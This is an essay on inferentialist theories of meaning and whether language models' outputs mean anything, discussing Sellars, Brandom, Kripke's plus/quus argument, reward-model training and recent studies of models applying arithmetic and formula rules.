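- **Within language.** From "It's raining" she concludes, "The streets will be wet."
- **From language to action.** She says, "I'll take my umbrella," and takes it.

Harman's conceptual roles include much the same links. But Sellars was interested in both what causes the moves and whether they are correct. A child who says "rain" when she sees a garden sprinkler has moved from perception to language, but she has broken a rule.

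Many good inferences don't depend on logical form. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, points out that the inference from "It is raining" to "The streets will be wet" has the same form as the inference from "It is raining" to "The streets will be dry". Only the first is good, because of what the words mean. Philosophers call this a material inference. Sellars thought it was good even without the premise "If it rains, the streets get wet", which a logician might say the speaker relies on but leaves unstated. In his view, the premise only states openly what speakers already accept.

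He also saw that people can't learn their first language by studying its rules, because they would already need a language to understand the rules. He proposed that adults who know the rules train a child until she makes the right moves. Later she learns to talk about the rules and can train others.

### Assertion as a commitment

Robert Brandom developed Sellars's idea into a theory of what people do when they assert something. The speaker commits herself to the claim and to what follows from it. She also permits others to rely on it, and she owes them a reason if they challenge it. If she can meet the challenge, she is entitled to the claim. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

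Blouw (2017), in *Inferential Role Semantics for Natural Language*, compares this to dancing, where a step forward by one partner makes a step back appropriate for the other. If someone says that she often goes sailing, her listeners can infer that she spends time on the water, and it then makes sense to ask whether she gets seasick.

Suppose Ana and Ben are discussing whether a cricket match will go ahead. The table shows how Ben might keep score.

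| Move | Ana's position, according to Ben |
|---|---|
| Ana says that it rained all night. | She is committed to the rain, and so to a wet pitch. |
| Ben asks how she knows. | She is still committed, but owes him a reason. |
| Ana says that she heard it on the roof. | She is entitled to her claim, and Ben may repeat it to others. |
| Ana says that the pitch is dry. | She is committed to both a wet pitch and a dry one, and can't be entitled to both. |
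| Ben points out the conflict. | She has to withdraw a claim or reject the inference from rain to a wet pitch. |
| Ana says that the covers were on. | She is committed to rain, covers and a dry pitch, which don't conflict. |

The inference from rain to a wet pitch was good until Ana mentioned the covers. Unlike a valid argument in ordinary logic, a material inference can fail when someone adds a premise.

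The score depends on who is keeping it. If Ben knows that the covers were torn, he will think Ana's claims imply a wet pitch, though she doesn't know they do. Brandom uses this to answer the worry that people with different beliefs can't share meanings. Ben can understand Ana without making all her inferences, as long as he can keep track of what follows for each of them. But he still has to know which of his words to match with hers, a problem Field's measure also had.

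### Plus and quus

For Wittgenstein, Sellars and Brandom, language requires a difference between right and wrong moves. In 1982 Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, argued that it is very hard to find any fact about a speaker that could make this difference. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, set out his main example. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 plus 57, and she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

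x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done so far fits quus as well as it fits addition. If she meant quus, she should have said 5.

The sceptic wants to know what makes 125 the answer that agrees with what she meant. He isn't questioning arithmetic or asking which answer she will give. She might say that she learned to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. But she has only ever counted heaps of a limited size, so the sceptic can ask the same question about what she meant by "count".

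She was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked, but that doesn't show that she meant addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she usually forgets to carry when she is tired, then the function that fits all her dispositions isn't addition, and her tired answers are correct by that function. We could leave out those answers, but we would need a reason other than that they are wrong. She also has no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so her readiness to say 125 rules out Kripke's version of quus but not a version that differs from addition only for those numbers.

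The argument applies to any theory that identifies meaning with the transitions a system actually makes. Researchers who have a network's weights can calculate its output for any input it can take. But if it answers 5 to 68 plus 57, they can't tell from the weights whether it is making a mistake in addition or correctly applying quus. A complete account of which thoughts lead to which in someone's brain would leave the same question open. Basing conceptual roles on ideal reasoning, an option Block considered, wouldn't answer it, because describing ideal reasoning already requires a standard for what counts as a mistake.

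Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a standard of correctness in what training selected for, and Williams looks for one in what training rewarded. Either standard explains why some outputs count as failures, but the sceptic can raise the same doubt about training. If no sum in the training data includes a number of 57 or more, training rewards computing quus exactly as much as adding.

Kripke himself answered that correctness depends on a community. If the woman says 5, other people will correct her, and there is no deeper fact about what she meant. This explains how one person can be wrong, but a community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask what makes its next verdict agree with its past practice. Kripke accepted that there is no further fact here either, which is a large concession. Barman and colleagues add that the community's practice settles which answer counts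 as correct but doesn't explain what ability produces it.

### Testing whether models can apply a rule

Barman and colleagues argue that a model can do well on a fixed set of questions, even unfamiliar ones, without having learned a rule that covers further cases. So they tested whether models could form a general rule, apply it to new values and keep applying it as problems got longer. For most of these tests they used openly available models with up to 70 billion weights, and they switched off the extended reasoning of the Qwen3 models.

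One test used 214 pairs of word problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula,

f(a, b, c, d) = (a − b − c)d.

It then had to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and another 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is 205 × 17, or $3,485.

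Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were almost equally good at solving the second problem directly, getting 91.6% and 90.2% right, but they differed much more when they had to apply their formulas, getting 86.9% and 72.0%. When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, their scores with the formula fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula for more than 85% of the problems.

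These drops seem to come more from the large numbers than from the formulas. In a control test, the researchers told Qwen3-32B which quantity went with which variable and let it solve the 13-digit problems directly. It got 45.3% right, about the same as with the formula. A person who fully understood the eggs problem might also get a 13-digit multiplication wrong.

Another test showed that models can answer correctly without properly applying the rule. The researchers gave the models 500 yes-or-no questions in geometry, such as whether three points lie on a line, and stated the rule for deciding each one. They checked the working behind every correct answer. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, but only 17.6% both correctly and with sound working.

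For the test of repeated application, each prompt included a procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time, and the model had to record every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% for five-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. Qwen3-32B's correct sums seldom came from its recorded steps, since only 28 of the 594 matched the result of the last step. When it added 55,900 and 40,560, for example, it wrote a zero for every digit in its record and ended in a state that would return 100,000, but it still gave the correct answer, 96,460. The paper's main text counts 24 of the model's 90 correct five-digit sums as carrying out the procedure correctly, but an appendix seems to count none.

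The researchers also trained small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, got 76% of sums right within that range and none right with 21 or 22 digits. When they gave it markers showing which digits belonged in the same column, it got 73% right with 21 or 22 digits and 34% right with 23 or 24. The markers made the model much more likely to extend its training correctly to longer numbers, though they didn't show it how to carry.

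Barman and colleagues expect anything that has learned a rule to get gradually worse as problems grow, so they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the model hasn't learned it. The collapse is reasonable evidence about ability, but it doesn't answer Kripke. A model that fails at 21 digits might be adding badly, or it might have learned a function that matches addition only up to 20 digits. Even a model that never failed would have done only finitely many sums. The results also may not apply to stronger systems that reason at length or use a calculator.

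The most useful result is the distinction between getting the answer and carrying out the procedure. Still, a written record doesn't always show accurately how a system reached its answer. People, for example, can add correctly and then give a muddled account of their method.

### Feedback as correction

Chatbots are trained in a way that looks rather like the correction of a child. Reto Gubelmann defends language models by arguing that the problem of connecting their symbols to things depends on theories of meaning that a pragmatist needn't accept. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, go further and argue that Brandom's theory suits these models better than distributional or truth-based theories do.

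Part of their case is that a language model can infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple" although no programmer gave it the premise that all apples are fruit. It learned the inference from text in which people make it, which is roughly how Sellars thought material inference worked.

They also appeal to training on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. For each pair, this training reduces the quantity

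−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

r₁ is the score of the answer people preferred, and r₂ is the score of the other. The penalty is about 0.31 if r₁ is 2 and r₂ is 1, and about 1.31 if the scores are reversed. The engineers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a further penalty if it changes too much. Arai and Tsugawa regard a low rating as a form of what Brandom calls sanctioning, by which people enforce their norms. They conclude that a chatbot's answers are correct or incorrect by the standards of a practice it shares with people.

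But a dog that gets a biscuit for sitting has also learned from people's reactions, and it isn't asserting anything when it sits. Sellars's child differs from the dog because she eventually judges other people's moves. Arai and Tsugawa note that models now sometimes do something similar, when engineers use one to rate another's answers. This rating of answers is a better reason to treat a model as a participant than the ratings it gets from people, although a model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer might only be extending the pattern of their ratings.

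Ratings also measure what people approve of. Arai and Tsugawa accept that a model trained on text that describes every apple as rainbow-coloured would probably describe apples that way too, and that people could train it to give unethical answers by rating its ethical ones badly. They respond by adopting a consensus theory of truth, in which the truth of a model's output depends on agreement among the language's users. This theory has difficulty with the example of the bridge with a hidden crack, because everyone who writes about the bridge might agree that it is safe.

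Brandom insists that what people do can differ from what they ought to do. To account for this, Arai and Tsugawa distinguish two points of view. People inside a practice treat its rules as binding, while an observer can describe the same behaviour as a set of dispositions. This distinction may explain how rules can exist in a physical world, but it doesn't show that a chatbot treats rules as binding. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models reason in the way that Brandom thinks using concepts requires.

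### Who keeps the score

Fenoglio also relies on Brandom but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks with a language model, the model supplies possible moves in a language game, and the person does all the scorekeeping, deciding what those moves count for. Suppose Ben asks a chatbot whether the covers were on, and it says they were. Ben decides whether to believe it. If he tells the team and the answer is false, they will blame him or the company that runs the chatbot. If nobody reads the answer, it has no standing.

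Allen's Elenchus system works much like this. An expert states claims and denials about a subject, and a language model looks for conflicts among them. The expert can withdraw a claim, refine it or reject the supposed conflict. Only the conflicts the expert accepts enter the final record of what follows from what. The expert can filter out the model's false alarms, but conflicts the model misses are a more serious problem.

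Fenoglio thinks greater ability would not change a model's position. Undertaking a commitment means having a place in a practice where others can challenge you, penalise you and stop taking your word. Behaviour alone can't show that a system has such a place, just as playing good chess doesn't make someone a member of the chess club. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine this standing.

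This is a reasonable account of responsibility as things are now, but a less convincing account of who can mean something. A two-year-old can mean something when she asks for milk, even though nobody holds her to her word. Fenoglio also discusses an experiment in which interacting language models developed conventions, and says that these become norms only when people take them up. But a human group's conventions can count as norms without outsiders' approval. If machines corrected one another and acted on the corrections, we would need a further reason to say that the norms weren't theirs.

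Even if Fenoglio is right, the words a model produces can be meaningful. Ben can read the sentence about the covers, check it and rely on it, because it is in a language he shares with other people. On this view the sentence has meaning even though the model hasn't meant anything by it.

### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny even that the sentence has a literal meaning. Their argument is short:

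1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it had certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to mean that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge her statement false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" meant, even though nobody else understood it that way.

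They then extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages with different conventions, so something has to connect a speaker's words to one set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. The necessary intentions needn't be conscious. Sita intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat".

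To support the second premise, they point out that tokens often aren't meaningful units, and that "bat" gets the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same kind of network could also process proteins or brain scans. They conclude from how models are trained that if a model intends anything, it is only to predict the next token.

The point about "bat" holds only for a model's initial vector for the word, which attention then changes, as it does with "bank". Experiments that alter these later vectors have changed what models write. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these vectors are still open to many interpretations. But on their own account, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour. Whether a network has such connections is at least partly an experimental question, which a description of its training doesn't settle.

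### Conceptual role as a reply

Piantadosi and Hill would say that a model's words get their meaning from their conceptual roles, with no need for intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the easiest case, the word "and". They grant for the sake of argument that the usual rules give "and" its meaning and that a model conforms to them. But an electronic AND gate fits the same pattern, since it outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Its 1s and 0s could stand for true and false, bright and dim, or high and low voltage. The pattern therefore gives the meaning of "and" only if it joins claims that can be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have argued that a model's outputs aren't claims, so they conclude that its "and" lacks that meaning.

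If we let 0 stand for true and 1 for false, the gate computes "or" instead of "and", so a small pattern settles little about meaning. But a conceptual role theorist thinks the other words in a sentence get their meaning from their own roles, not from the rules for "and". Assuming, before considering those roles, that a model's sentences have no content begs the question against her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's stronger argument is that the whole system of roles can be reinterpreted, which is the problem of swapping Socrates for a dog.

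### Replies to the argument from intentions

If the argument is sound, we need to explain why people find chatbots so informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's output to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand and that happens to look like an English sentence. A reader can pretend that an English speaker wrote it. They call the meaning attributed in this way ersatz meaning, and accept that people can gain knowledge by attributing it. For example, if a chatbot produces the sentence "A bat is a mammal that can fly", it is useful to read it as being about the animal.

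Unlike the ant's trail, which has no connection with English, a model's sentences depend on an enormous amount of English writing, much as Lederman and Mahowald's photocopies depend on an original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond to the statistics of text and not to whether anyone can understand it. If a community's language had the same grammar and word patterns as English but quite different meanings, a model trained on its writings would plausibly end up with the same weights.

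This is true, but it is also true of the photocopier, which would produce the same marks from a page in either language. The copies would still mean what the originals mean, and that would differ between the communities. So the example shows that the weights alone don't determine what the outputs mean, but it doesn't show that the outputs mean nothing. This reply is less decisive for models than for photocopiers, because a model writes sentences that nobody has written before.

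Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer Mandelkern and Linzen, who think that belonging to a linguistic community is enough for reference. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. To refer to the emperor, the person has to intend to use the name as others do. The example shows that speakers can depart from a community's use by intending to, but not that they need an extra intention whenever they follow it.

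Brandom's theory suggests another reply. Arai and Tsugawa point out that it explains language through public norms before it explains minds, so it can leave open whether models have intentions. Ben could find out what Sita meant by asking whether the thing in the window has wings. If she says yes, her other commitments show which kind of bat she was talking about. A chatbot can answer such questions too, and if it says that the bat has wings and eats insects, that is a good reason to take "bat" to mean the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that "wings" and "insects" also need interpreting. So do Sita's answers, unless her intentions already have definite contents.

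Kripke's argument makes it hard to take those contents for granted. If Sita intends to add, the sceptic will ask what makes this an intention to add rather than to apply quus. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain implicit intentions by the way concepts lead to behaviour, which is the sort of fact that Kripke said was not enough. They could leave the contents of people's thoughts for another theory to explain, but that theory might also apply to a network.

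### Following a norm and conforming to it

Someone who happens to stop at every red light conforms to the law, but she follows it only if the law is part of why she stops. A test score can show that a system conforms to a norm in the cases tested. To show that it follows the norm, we would need evidence that it treats some of its own actions as mistakes and changes what it does next as a result.

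How a system responds to correction could provide some of this evidence. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil that she forgot to carry in one sum. If the pupil understands what was wrong, she will fix other sums with the same mistake, leave the correct ones alone and spot the mistake in a friend's work. A pupil who has only learned that the teacher disliked one answer will change only that answer. Researchers could test models the same way, using an invented procedure so that the models couldn't have learned the corrections from text.

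In a harder test, researchers could give high ratings to sums with a carrying mistake while also letting the model count the objects being added. A model that only matched its ratings would keep making the mistake, while one that followed the rule for addition might report that the ratings and the count disagreed. To use this test, the researchers would have to reject the view that whatever the raters approve is correct. If the whole community made the same mistake and stood by it, under Kripke's answer there would be no reason to call it a mistake.

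Researchers could also look inside the network for a state that affects both how it does a sum and how it judges someone else's. If changing that state altered both, the network would probably be using the same standard for both tasks. Fenoglio reviews studies in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked, and other work in which models' reports about their own states were limited and very unreliable. A model that can describe its own tendency is closer to citing a rule than one that only has the tendency, but to cite a rule it would also have to treat departures from it as mistakes.

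A sceptic could reinterpret all these results, since each comes from a finite number of cases. The same is true of the evidence that people follow rules, so it is unreasonable to ask more of a machine. Evidence about correction still wouldn't satisfy Fenoglio, because it concerns what a system does and not its position among others. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund, the customer will hold the shop to it. To show that the chatbot had made a commitment of its own, we would have to find that people held the chatbot itself to the promise and that it lost something by breaking it.
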